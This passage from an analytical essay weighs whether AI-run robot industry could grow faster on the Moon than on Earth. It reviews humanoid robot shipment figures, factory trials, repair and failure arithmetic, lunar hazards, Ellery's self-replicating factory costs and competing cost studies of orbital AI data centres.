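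Lee's favourite example is a wheeled robot that delivers lunch at four miles an hour. He saw these robots, made by Starship Technologies (unrelated to SpaceX's Starship), at George Mason University and wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed a breakthrough. He suspects that reliability, repair labour and thin profit margins held them back. Driverless cars have also spread slowly. Waymo's software handled 99% of situations a decade ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build them and win approval from regulators.

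Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. He doesn't think that prototype exists yet.

Cotra answers that humanoid robots already exist in the thousands, and that their "brains" are the main thing keeping them from being useful. If the brains became good enough, they would already have many bodies to run, and factories would be making more each year. Lee agrees that production would then follow a predictable curve. Going from 50,000 robots a year to 100 million takes 11 doublings, or 11 years at one doubling a year. So their timetables are fairly close once a good robot exists, and they disagree mostly about how soon that will be.

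Lee also worries about repair. He imagines a robot that works for a week before a motor in its elbow wears out and it has to go back to the factory. A human body can work for decades, partly because a cut finger heals, and nobody knows how to manufacture anything similar.

He therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with specialised machines and hire people for the rest, such as carrying a box of parts to the robot. Cotra thinks a large AI population might need only thousands of human helpers. Lee thinks it would need far more, because mines, forests and telephone poles are scattered across the world and each needs somebody nearby.

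Unautomated tasks are a bigger problem on the Moon than on Earth. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do them, but there is nobody on the Moon to do so. However, a lunar industry doesn't have to be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense. It could import its chips and get help from operators on Earth, so it might become possible well before self-sufficient AI does.

Lee also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared, restarting the plants might take decades, even if the machines and textbooks remained. Factories everywhere have smaller versions of this problem. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) describes experienced chemical workers who can diagnose a machine from its noise and vibration. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of knowledge because it is valuable, and very capable AI to work out the rest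 by trial and error. That is plausible for a common machine on Earth. Robots running the first furnace on the Moon would have no experienced workers to learn from, so they would depend entirely on trial and error.

### How many humanoid robots there are, and what they do

Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of September its count had passed 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counterpoint expects shipments of more than 50,000 for the year, up from 16,000 in 2025.

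The exact number of humanoid robots shipped in the same half-year is unknown, and counts differ by about a factor of two. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo, *IDC*, 2026). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (廖, *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, 2026). All the counts that include a growth rate show steep growth.

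Most humanoid robots come from China. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Figure and Tesla, the best-known American makers, each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025. So Tesla's Optimus, the robot Musk's von Neumann remark was about, is still a small part of the industry.

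Few of these robots work in factories. Counterpoint estimates that 13% of the half-year's shipments went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, or about 4,000 robots in total. Over 60% went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts industrial and commercial uses together above 70%, so the categories are loose, but "commercial" includes many uses other than manufacturing.

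The factory share may grow quickly. 潮新闻 reports that the carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 of its own humanoids into its plants in 2026, and that the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology has ordered 2,000. The table gives results from some places where robots already work or have run long trials. Most come from Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and Rivière and Denain's survey *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026).

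| Robot and task | Success | Speed against a person |
|---|---|---|
| PIABOT G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | Not given | As little as 12.9 seconds a cycle, against about 18 |
| PIABOT G2, electronics plant | 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error | Not given |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | 99% | About the same |
| DYNA's robot, folding napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | 60% |
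| Figure's humanoid, sorting parcels | Over 95% for an hour | About a quarter |
| Aitu's robot, separating pieces of fabric | 97% on one type of fabric | 20 to 30% |

The best of these are useful. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up some of the difference. Each robot in the table does one narrow job, though. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids perform single steps well but can't yet run a whole production flow without people. Aitu expects its robot to pay for itself in about 18 months, much longer than the six weeks Binder calculates for a robot that matches a person.

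### Unfamiliar jobs and long ones

Building a factory means doing thousands of different jobs, many of them only once. In September 2026 Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where it had never trained, asking it to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that the robots completed 56% of the trials. A version that hadn't first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed only 9%. This large gain from more data supports Cotra's view that brains are the bigger problem.

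Assembly is harder. When Rivière and Denain surveyed the field, no robot had assembled a piece of IKEA furniture unaided. The closest could position the wooden planks, but a person drove in all the screws. An engineering professor told 潮新闻 that screws remain difficult for humanoids because threads run in different directions and some nuts are slightly out of shape. This also makes repair difficult, since much of it consists of removing screws and putting them back.

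These results are changing quickly, as XDOF's test shows, so a survey from February is already slightly out of date. Newer tests measure whether a model can learn a job on the spot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one in which each model practises a task five times in simulation, keeps only its own notes and code, and is then tested on ten new scenes. For a robot arriving at a half-built lunar factory, learning on the spot would matter more than any particular skill.

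Small error rates also add up over long shifts. A robot that does a task every 13 seconds and gets 99% of them right makes a mistake about every 21 minutes. At 99.9%, it makes one about every three and a half hours. This hardly matters if the robot can pick up what it dropped, but if the mistake jams a machine, another robot has to notice and clear the jam.

### Hours between failures

Companies publish far less about breakdowns, such as a dead motor, than about errors, such as a dropped part. The best-documented long trial took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina in 2025. Over ten months, Figure's previous model, Figure 02, worked for about 1,250 hours, or about a sixth of the total time. It moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, one every 50 seconds of work. The investor research firm Sacra says the main reliability lessons came from the electronics in the forearm and wrist, which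 Figure redesigned for its next model. Figure has since put 40 of the new robots into the same plant.

Chinese trials have had similar interruptions. A 潮新闻 reporter found that the humanoids at a Zeekr car factory had all gone back to the laboratory for retuning. Other companies had repeatedly turned down requests to visit, most often giving the same explanation.

Short trials can't show how long a robot lasts. If breakdowns happen at random, a run of t hours without one shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average time between breakdowns is more than about t/3. DYNA's 24-hour run without human help therefore shows that its robot averages at least about eight hours between breakdowns. To demonstrate an average of 1,000 hours, a company would need 3,000 robot-hours without a breakdown. It could run 100 robots for 30 hours, but that wouldn't reveal parts that wear out after a year.

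Conventional robot arms are much more reliable, and their makers commonly quote tens of thousands of hours between failures. But such an arm has about six joints and is bolted to a clean floor, while a humanoid has 30 or so and has to keep its balance. With joints of equal quality, the humanoid would fail about five times as often. Binder's point that robots needn't look like people therefore applies to repair too, and a lunar factory would probably do best with as few humanoids as possible.

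### Factories that run in the dark

Some factories already run without anyone in the room. Fanuc, formerly Fujitsu Fanuc, opened its plant for robots that make robots, and since about 2001 it has been able to leave lines near Mount Fuji running unattended for up to 30 days. At a Philips razor factory in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms worked around the clock in 2012, but the plant still needed several dozen workers a shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China.

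A factory that can run unattended for a month still needs people to stock the shelves beforehand, collect the finished robots afterwards, and repair the machines in between. The table shows what people still do in several of the most automated settings.

| Setting | What the robots do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fanuc's robot plants | Machine parts and assemble robots | Supply bought-in parts, maintain and retool the lines |
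| Amazon's Vulcan picking arm | Picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods | Handle whatever it can't |
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloads boxes from containers | Bring it to the next container |
| BMW's trial of Figure 02 | Placed metal sheets for welding | Put up safety barriers, improved the 5G network |
| Aitu's garment robots | Load fabric into machines | Everything between the machines, and fitting different hands for different steps |
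| Autonomous mining trucks | Haul ore around the clock | Supervise and service the trucks |

People in such plants mostly do maintenance, change lines over between products, make tools, and handle problems the designers didn't expect. A lunar factory could avoid some changeovers by making few products, but one that copies itself would have to make many, since it makes all of its own parts.

The biggest job, building the plant, isn't in the table because it comes first. Rivière and Denain report that construction robots handle only single steps, such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying, because building sites change constantly. Construction makes up about a fifth of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, so growth would depend heavily on one of the tasks robots currently do worst.

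Tesla and Figure both plan to use robots on their own production lines, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. This would lower the cost of a robot and give the companies practice, but the lines would still rely on bought-in parts, as Fanuc's plant does.

### What the Moon adds

*Space AI* (Wang, 2025) lists ways space differs from the places where engineers usually develop AI: radiation, vacuum, repeated heating and cooling, little energy, slow communication, and no easy access for maintenance. The Moon has all of these conditions, as well as dust.

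Lunar dust grains are sharp because no wind or water has rounded them, and they pick up electric charge and cling to surfaces. They wear down seals and joints and cover solar panels and radiators. On the Apollo missions, dust stiffened the moving joints of the astronauts' suits within a few days. Sealed covers would help protect a robot's joints but make them harder to cool and to open for repair.

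In the Moon's vacuum, machines are difficult to cool, ordinary greases slowly evaporate, and bare metal surfaces that rub together can weld. Away from the poles, every machine also swings between boiling heat and extreme cold about 12 times a year, which cracks solder and drains batteries. The Chinese firm Unitree has shown a humanoid walking through snow at −47 °C for several hours, but the lunar night is more than 100 degrees colder and lasts two weeks.

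Radiation corrupts computer memory and gradually damages chips, so space agencies often fly old, toughened processors. The main computer of NASA's Perseverance rover uses a design from the 1990s, which couldn't run a modern robot-control model. A factory could bury its main computers under regolith and direct the robots by radio, leaving only simpler electronics exposed.

Five rovers have driven on the Moon without a crew for long enough to give some idea of how long machines last there.

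| Rover | Landed | Distance | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunokhod 1 (Soviet Union) | 1970 | 10.5 km | About ten months |
| Lunokhod 2 (Soviet Union) | 1973 | 39 km | About four months, then overheated |
| Yutu (China) | 2013 | 114 m | Drove for about six weeks; instruments worked until 2016 |
| Yutu-2 (China) | 2019 | 1.6 km | About five years |
| Pragyan (India) | 2023 | 100 m | Less than one lunar day |

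Yutu-2 survived dozens of lunar nights over five years, but it shut down during each one. It covered less than a metre a day on average, so its wheels got very little use by factory standards. All five rovers explored, and none repaired or built anything. Robotic missions have brought home about 4 kilograms of lunar soil in total, while the 1980 NASA team's leanest factory would have needed 4,500 tonnes to make one copy of itself.

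Lunokhod 2 is the most useful case for judging whether robots could handle repairs. Its open lid brushed against a crater wall and picked up soil, which fell onto the radiator when the lid closed. The rover overheated and failed. A person with a brush could have saved it, and perhaps a second robot could have too. A factory with hundreds of robots would have that help available, so the record of lone rovers is a somewhat too pessimistic guide to factory maintenance.

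Robots have already done some repairs in space. Since 2011, controllers on the ground have used Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot on the outside of the International Space Station, to replace failed electrical boxes. The boxes were designed to come out easily, and the new ones came from Earth.

Operators on Earth, working with a delay of about three seconds, could also make decisions that lunar robots can't yet make themselves. The company 1X already sells a home robot that remote experts can take over for unfamiliar chores. Metzger's 2013 plan needed several hundred thousand people to steer 100,000 robots directly. If those robots needed a person only 1% of the time, 1,000 operators on duty at once would be enough, which would take about 4,200 people working 40-hour weeks. But operators can't make up for a robot's physical limits, such as a hand that can't reach a broken valve.

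### When repair uses up the growth

Suppose a robot industry would grow at a rate of 0.9 per year if nothing failed, but has to scrap and replace a fifth of its machines each year. Its growth rate is then 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 per year, so it doubles about once a year. Now suppose that each robot needs R hours of repair for every 1,000 hours it works, and that other robots do the repairs.

This costs the industry twice, because the repairing robot isn't building anything and the broken one stands idle. Repair work also wears out the robots that do it. If r is R/1,000, the share of robot time left for production is (1 − r)/(1 + r), so

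g = 0.9 × (1 − r)/(1 + r) − 0.2

| Repair hours per 1,000 hours of work (R) | Time left for production | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| 50 | 90% | 0.61 | 1.1 years |
| 100 | 82% | 0.54 | 1.3 years |
| 200 | 67% | 0.40 | 1.7 years |
| 300 | 54% | 0.28 | 2.4 years |
| 400 | 43% | 0.19 | 3.7 years |
| 500 | 33% | 0.10 | 6.9 years |
| 600 | 25% | 0.03 | 28 years |
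| 636 | 22% | 0 | Never |

Low repair needs barely slow growth, and growth doesn't stop until each robot needs nearly two hours of repair for every three it works, but annual doubling becomes impossible well before that. If Lee's robot with the bad elbow worked around the clock for a week and then took another robot two days to fix, it would have an R of about 286 and a doubling time of 2.3 years.

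R also depends on who does the repairs. If a skilled technician could keep a robot going with 40 hours of work per 1,000 hours, the industry would double in 1.1 years. Robots three to ten times slower than the technician would need 120 to 400 hours, and the industry would double in 1.4 to 3.7 years. Better control would therefore speed up growth even if the robots broke just as often.

The table includes only repairs to the robots. If the furnaces, printers and excavators they tend together needed as much repair as the robots, growth would stop at an R of 350.

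Waiting for parts can slow growth as much as the repair itself. If a robot with an R of 100 breaks down once every 1,000 hours, waiting a week for a part from Earth each time raises the doubling time from 1.3 years to 1.6, and waiting a month raises it to 2.8. The average wait would be about a week if a cargo ship left for the Moon at every opportunity, based on Musk's figures of a launch window every ten days and a two-day flight.

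A store of spares would remove the wait, and swapping a whole forearm takes much less time than repairing one. Control software can also keep some damaged robots moving. Rivière and Denain describe software from the company SkildAI that adapts within moments to a jammed motor or a missing limb, so a damaged robot might at least walk to the workshop. These measures lower R, but the spare forearms still have to be made.

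Early on, replacement parts could come from Earth. In Metzger's model a humanoid weighs 150 kilograms, so if each one needed 2% of its mass in new parts every year, the 60 robots in his cheaper case would use 180 kilograms a year. The 100,000 robots in his faster case would use 300 tonnes a year, seven times the total mass that plan lands on the Moon. Long before it had that many robots, the factory would have to make its own robot joints, including the bearings.

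## Would the growth happen in space rather than on Earth?

Robots that could make their own bearings on the Moon could also make them on Earth, where ore, air, water, spare parts and customers are close by. So even if lunar factories could copy themselves, their owners would need a reason to build them there rather than on Earth.

Modest differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in size over a decade. Suppose two companies each start with 100 tonnes of machines, and the one on Earth doubles its stock every year while the one on the Moon doubles its stock every two years. After ten years the Earth company has 102,400 tonnes, 32 times the lunar company's 3,200. The table keeps the Earth company's doubling time at one year and varies the lunar company's.

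| Lunar doubling time | Lunar industry after ten years | How many times larger the Earth industry is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 102,400 tonnes | 1 |
| 1.5 years | 10,200 tonnes | 10 |
| 2 years | 3,200 tonnes | 32 |
| 3 years | 1,000 tonnes | 102 |
| 5 years | 400 tonnes | 256 |

Assuming an equal start also overstates the Moon's prospects, because delivering a seed there is expensive. Launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit costs about $1,500 today, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026). At Metzger's ratio of four kilograms in orbit for each one landed on the Moon, a 100-tonne seed would cost about $600 million to deliver, not including the cost of building it.

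Lunar rock is no better as an ore than rock found on Earth. Casey Handmer, a physicist who runs the synthetic-fuel company Terraform Industries, compares it to ordinary volcanic basalt in *How to build a lunar mass driver* (2026). A tonne of basalt contains about $1,300 worth of metals but sells for about $20 as gravel, because separating the metals takes so much energy. Basalt is plentiful on Earth, but miners ignore it because they have richer ores.

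The best natural advantage of space is sunlight. A solar panel in the right orbit collects three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. But a growing industry needs more than energy. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder finds that free energy would raise the fastest possible growth rate from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, which shortens the doubling time from about seven months to five and a half. Needing twice as much machinery for the same output would slow growth by much more than free energy would speed it up.

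The Earth company could also move to the Moon later. After ten years, it could match its lunar rival by shipping 3% of its machines there. That would take about 128 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each, and cost about $1.3 billion at $100 a kilogram or about $19 billion at today's price. So the case for starting early on the Moon is strongest if launches stay expensive, but SpaceX is planning to make them cheaper.

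### How many doublings Earth has room for

Growth on Earth must eventually stop, and the available power gives a rough idea of the limit. The world's power stations produce about 3.5 terawatts on average. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) gives the strength of sunlight as 1,361 watts per square metre and Earth's radius as 6,371 kilometres, so Earth's disc intercepts about 174,000 terawatts.

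People would run short of land long before they used all of that. Forethought estimates that powering 100 gigawatts of data centres with solar would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. At that density, solar farms covering a tenth of Earth's land would supply 150 to 300 terawatts.

Nuclear plants need less land, but all the energy they release ends up as heat. About 1,900 terawatts of extra heat, spread over the planet, would warm it roughly as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels mostly avoid this problem because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. Power beamed down from satellites would add heat, as nuclear power does.

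| Limit | Power (terawatts) | Doublings of today's electricity supply |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms on a tenth of Earth's land | 150 to 300 | 5 to 6 |
| Added heat equal to doubled carbon dioxide | 1,900 | 9 |
| 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 8,700 | 11 |
| All the sunlight reaching Earth | 174,000 | 16 |
| The Sun's entire output | 386 trillion | 47 |

The figure for the Sun comes from *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues at Google, 2025). The table omits ore because Binder doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier, as he said on Forethought's podcast.

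Industry has room to double between five and eleven times on Earth, and at least 30 more times in space. In Binder's model, electricity takes four years to double after full automation and two years to double again. If it then doubled every year, industry would run short of land after about ten years and be using 5% of sunlight after about 15. With a doubling time of three years, which is closer to a solar-powered economy with today's technology, industry would reach the same limits after roughly 16 to 34 years. Demand for ordinary goods might run out sooner, since Binder expects it to last for little more than three doublings.

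There is a good argument that a very fast-growing economy would eventually move into space, but it is a weak reason to start with a small seed now. If Starship ever launched 10 million tonnes a year, the most Musk expects, one year's flights could land about 2.5 million tonnes on the Moon. That is 25,000 times the mass of the 1980 seed, or 14.6 doublings. A seed that doubled every two years would need 29 years to grow that much.

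Engineers would still learn from early lunar plants how long furnace linings, seals and motors last on the Moon. That is a good reason to build pilot plants, which don't have to grow.

### Ellery's falling cost per kilogram

Ellery argues that self-replication gets around launch costs altogether. Suppose it costs $7.5 billion to put one 10-tonne factory on the Moon, or $750,000 per kilogram. Each factory makes two copies per generation, so their number triples. After 13 generations there are

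3¹³ = 1,594,323 factories

which together weigh about 16 million tonnes. Dividing the $7.5 billion by that mass gives about 47 cents per kilogram. Ellery's text says less than 50 cents, though the accompanying table says less than $1.25. At six months per generation, the process takes six and a half years.

An earlier paper by Ellery gets more than 2 million factories from the same assumptions, but its formula adds up the populations of all 13 generations, which counts the older factories repeatedly. The correct figure is 1.6 million.

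The arithmetic is correct, but it divides the cost of the first factory by the mass of all the others. This treats every later factory as free, which depends on four assumptions.

If factories fall short of full closure and each new one imports even 1% of its mass, the imports total 160,000 tonnes. The average cost per kilogram then can't fall below 1% of the price of landing a kilogram on the Moon, however many generations follow.

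| Share of mass imported | Cost at Ellery's $750,000 per kg landed | At $6,000 (about four times today's launch price) | At $400 (four times a hoped-for $100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $750 per kg | $6 | $0.40 |
| 1% | $7,500 per kg | $60 | $4 |
| 4% | $30,000 per kg | $240 | $16 |

At Ellery's starting price, importing 1% makes the result about 16,000 times more expensive, and Ellery's design does import salt from Earth. Cheaper rockets would lower the minimum cost set by these imports, but they would also remove much of the launch cost that replication is meant to avoid.

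The number of factories would triple each generation only if every copy worked and no factory broke down. If one copy in five didn't work and a tenth of the existing factories broke down for good in each generation, the number would grow 2.5-fold per generation. After 13 generations there would be about 149,000 factories, less than a tenth as many as without failures, and the cost would be about $5 per kilogram. If each factory made only one copy per generation and none failed, there would be 8,192 factories and the cost would be about $92 per kilogram.

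Ellery's estimate includes no operating costs. If every factory needed one operator on Earth at $100,000 a year, wages would come to $159 billion a year, or $10 per kilogram. Each year's wages would be over 20 times Ellery's figure for the entire cost.

Ellery accepts that most goods made on the Moon are too far from their customers and therefore proposes selling energy. Each of a million factories would build 1,000 satellites that collect solar power and beam it to Earth. If each satellite delivered just 3.5 kilowatts, the billion satellites would match the world's whole electricity supply. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would sell for about $1.5 trillion a year, but prices would fall as the satellites supplied more of the market. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also call getting the power back to Earth a major challenge for such schemes.

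The usual economic objection to projects like this is discounting, since investors value distant income less than immediate income. Ellery replies that a self-replicating factory's output grows faster than discounting reduces its value, which is correct at ordinary rates. Ellery expected development to take almost a decade and replication another six and a half years. At Ellery's benchmark return of 10%, a dollar earned 15 years from now is worth 24 cents today, a reduction that a million-fold increase in output easily offsets.

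But the right discount rate is the return investors could earn elsewhere, which the same robots would also raise. If factories on Earth doubled every year, investors could earn 100% a year there. A dollar invested in a lunar industry that doubled every two years would become $32 after ten years, but at that discount rate the $32 would be worth about three cents today, the same 32-fold gap as before. Replication makes industry cheaper on Earth as well as on the Moon, and industry on Earth does not need the initial $7.5 billion.

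Ellery reported in 2017 that the project had failed to attract private investors and would have to rely on governments. The estimated budget for a prototype was only $12 million to $15 million.

### What AI satellites would need launches to cost

Products used in space avoid the problem of distant customers. Handmer points out that almost everything profitably made in space and sold on Earth is information, which travels down by radio at almost no cost. AI computing would be a much larger version of the same business. It is also the only big near-term market anyone has proposed for lunar factories.

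SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply 120 kilowatts of computing from a satellite that spans 70 metres, nearly all of it solar panels and radiators, according to SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre*. Whether such satellites can compete with data centres on the ground depends mainly on launch prices. Forethought estimated what a Starship flight would cost SpaceX, assuming $90 million to build the rocket and 150 tonnes of cargo when SpaceX recovers both stages. The current Starship is designed to carry 100 tonnes, so the last column shows the estimate recalculated for that payload.

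| How often SpaceX reuses Starship | Cost per flight | Forethought's cost per kg | Cost per kg at 100 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | $95 million | $475 | – |
| Booster ten times, ship once | $41 million | $228 | – |
| Both stages ten times | $14 million | $93 | $140 |
| Both stages 25 times | $7.6 million | $51 | $76 |
| Both stages 100 times | $2.9 million | $19 | $29 |

Launching on Starship would cost about a third as much per kilogram as launching does today, even if SpaceX threw the rocket away after every flight. Lowering the cost to $100 per kilogram requires reusing both stages, and SpaceX has never flown an upper stage twice.

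The Google team estimated the price another way, by extending the trend in SpaceX's prices, which have fallen by about 20% each time the total mass it has launched has doubled. If that continues, prices would drop below $200 a kilogram by about 2035, but this would require about 180 Starship flights a year. Starship had flown four times in 2026 by early December, and US regulators currently allow at most 145 launches a year from its approved sites.

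The price of a launch also differs from its cost. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that SpaceX's profit margins could be as high as 75%, so a launch that cost $60 a kilogram might sell for nearly $250. SpaceX would pay only the cost for its own satellites, giving it an advantage over rivals that have to buy launches from it.

### What the cost studies found

Several groups published cost estimates for orbital data centres in 2025 and 2026. The simplest, from a Google team, compares the cost of launching a satellite with the cost of electricity on Earth. At $200 a kilogram, launching a satellite like today's Starlinks would cost about $810 a year for each kilowatt it supplies, spread over its lifetime. US data centres pay $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt for electricity. The two costs are comparable, but the launch figure leaves out the cost of building the satellite.

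Forethought included the rest of the hardware and estimated that a gigawatt of computing on the ground costs $37 billion to $43 billion over five years, of which $25.6 billion is for the computing equipment. In orbit it costs $48 billion if launches are $250 a kilogram, $35 billion at $100 and $30 billion at $50. Computing in orbit and on the ground therefore cost about the same when launches are near $100 a kilogram, a fifteenth of today's price.

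Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, are more pessimistic in *To Boldly Go*. They compared the cost of a 16-chip AI cluster in orbit and on the ground. After allowing for spare chips and time lost to radiation, an hour of one chip's time costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on the ground. Launch accounts for $1.6 million of the $4.1 million needed to put the cluster in space.

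Consulting firms disagree about the prospects for orbital data centres. BCG finds that they cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as those on Earth today and are unlikely ever to compete on cost, while Bain & Company's *Orbital data centers* suggests they could start to scale up in the early 2030s.

| Study | Cost in space today | When space could compete |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and colleagues | Not estimated | Around 2035, if launches fall to $200 per kg |
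| Forethought | Higher than on the ground | In 3 to 5 years if Starship stays on track, but with no meaningful share of computing before 2030 |
| Nishball and colleagues | Over 4 times the ground | About 2040, or the early 2030s if building on the ground gets much harder |
| BCG | 2.5 to 3 times the ground | Unlikely on cost |
| Bain & Company | Not given | Could begin scaling in the early 2030s |

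The two most detailed models give similar cost estimates, though their dates differ. Nishball and colleagues take SpaceX's goal to be a launch price of $250 a kilogram, and expect data centres in space to cost about 30% more than those on the ground by the early 2030s. In Forethought's model, a data centre in space is also about 28% more expensive than a grid-connected one on the ground at $250 a kilogram. The disagreement is mostly about how soon launches will get much cheaper than that.

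Both depend on a guess about how often chips will fail. A technician can replace a failed chip on Earth, but in orbit it stays broken and its share of the solar panels and radiators goes unused. At the 9% annual failure rate that Meta saw in one of its clusters, a satellite would lose 38% of its computing power over five years.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Forethought's study, *Will we really put data centers in space*, was too favourable to space in other ways. One argued that a data centre on the ground can keep running useful old chips, whereas a satellite has to come down after about five years. The same reader said the study's price for satellite bodies was about a hundredth of what competitive suppliers now charge. Another cited an estimate of $0.7 billion per gigawatt for cooling on the ground, against Forethought's $2.5 billion to $3 billion. These objections are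 reasonable, and accounting for them lowers the break-even launch price to below $100.

None of the studies supports Musk's estimate that space will be the cheapest place for AI by early 2029. A date in the 2030s is plausible if Starship becomes routinely reusable.

### Which parts would be worth making on the Moon

Even if orbital data centres are better than those on the ground, SpaceX could build them entirely on Earth. To compete, a lunar factory has to supply goods for less than the combined cost of making them on Earth and launching them.

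Solar panels are the best candidate for manufacture in space because they are heavy and cheap. In Forethought's model, panels like Starlink's weigh 17.6 kilograms and cost about $1,200 for each kilowatt they supply continuously. At $100 a kilogram, launching them would cost more than making them. Chips are a weaker candidate because computing equipment costs $25,600 per kilowatt and its most expensive parts weigh almost nothing.

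Radiators are heavy too. The light designs that make orbital data centres look affordable use carbon fibre, but the Moon has very little carbon, so a lunar factory would probably use aluminium. In tests at a NASA centre, carbon radiators shed about seven times as much heat per kilogram as ordinary metal ones. In Forethought's cautious case, radiators make up 13% of the satellite's mass, so radiators seven times heavier would make it nearly 80% heavier. The extra mass matters less if a mass driver launches the satellite, but the factory still has to make the extra metal.

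Panels and radiators together weigh 11 to 23 kilograms per kilowatt, depending on the design. Launching them from Earth at $100 a kilogram would cost $1,100 to $2,300 per kilowatt, or 3 to 7% of the $35,000 total. Making them on the Moon couldn't save much more than that in launch costs, even if the lunar factory and mass driver were free.

Handmer reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that launch makes up only 5% of a satellite's cost even at $500 a kilogram. Using Forethought's mass figures, the share would be more like 15 to 25% at that price, so the argument is much stronger at $100 a kilogram. Handmer concludes that a mass driver would make financial sense only if Earth's launch sites couldn't keep up with demand and launch prices rose sharply.

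Rockets could probably keep up with the growth for a long time. By Handmer's estimate, launching a terawatt of satellites a year would take 67,000 Starship flights, or one every eight minutes. Airlines already make about 100,000 flights a day, and a year of these launches would burn less than a week's worth of the world's oil consumption.

Chips would run out much sooner. Nishball and colleagues estimate that a gigawatt of AI computing takes 354,000 silicon wafers, and they put Terafab's full-size target at about a million wafers a month. That is enough for 34 gigawatts a year, compared with the terawatt Musk talks about. At SpaceX's 100 kilowatts per tonne, satellites with 34 gigawatts of computing would weigh 340,000 tonnes, about 3% of the most Musk expects Starship to launch in a year. Filling Starship's capacity would take about 30 times the chip output of a full-size Terafab.

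Cheap launches don't settle whether growth would happen in space, because they also make it cheaper to send equipment to the Moon. If launching a kilogram to orbit costs P, landing a kilogram of lunar machinery costs about 4P. If the machinery lasts ten years and investors want 15% a year, the return Nishball and colleagues assume for space projects today, its owner has to recover about a fifth of that cost, or 0.8P, every year. A plant that made its own mass in panels each year would therefore have freight costs of 0.8P per kilogram of panels, slightly less than the cost P of launching panels from Earth. One that made half its mass, like the 1980 seed, would have freight costs of 1.6P. Because all these costs are proportional to P, the comparison depends on how much the plant makes each year relative to its mass, not on the launch price.

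Self-replication greatly changes this result. If the plant had grown on the Moon at 96% closure, only 4% of its mass would have come from Earth, and freight would add about 0.03P to each kilogram of panels. The best economic argument for a self-replicating lunar factory is that, once large, it could deliver bulky products to orbit more cheaply than Earth could.

A lunar industry would take a long time to grow large enough to save much money. Replacing all 340,000 tonnes of launches a year would save at most $34 billion annually at $100 a kilogram. If the industry produced its own mass every year, it would have to weigh roughly 340,000 tonnes to make that much. Growing to that size from 100 tonnes takes 11.7 doublings, or about 23 years if it doubles every two years. Savings of $34 billion a year that started 23 years from now and never ended would be worth about $9 billion today at a 15%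 discount rate, or about $38 billion at 10%. Designing the seed alone might cost $20 billion on Shubov's low-end figure, so the project would lose money at 15% and might make money at 10%.

The order in which AI automates work also favours Earth over the Moon. Forethought expects AI to take over cognitive tasks before physical ones. If so, demand for AI computing will surge before robots can build a lunar factory, and companies will meet that demand from Earth.

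### Permits, crowded orbits and the advantage of going first

A company might still build in space because it can't get permission on the ground. Forethought reports that new US data centres can wait up to five years for a grid connection, and that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects by mid-2025. A satellite operator deals with a few federal agencies and can then launch the same design repeatedly.

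But companies have found ways around the queues. xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 122 days, partly by bringing its own gas turbines. Nishball and colleagues expect developers to move on to converted Bitcoin mines, on-site power plants and eventually new factories for turbines and transformers, with each option costing more than the last. They think data centre capacity outside China could rise from 89 gigawatts in 2026 to as much as 338 in 2030. A Forum reader adds that a company building on the ground can choose among many countries, while an American launch company has only one regulator.

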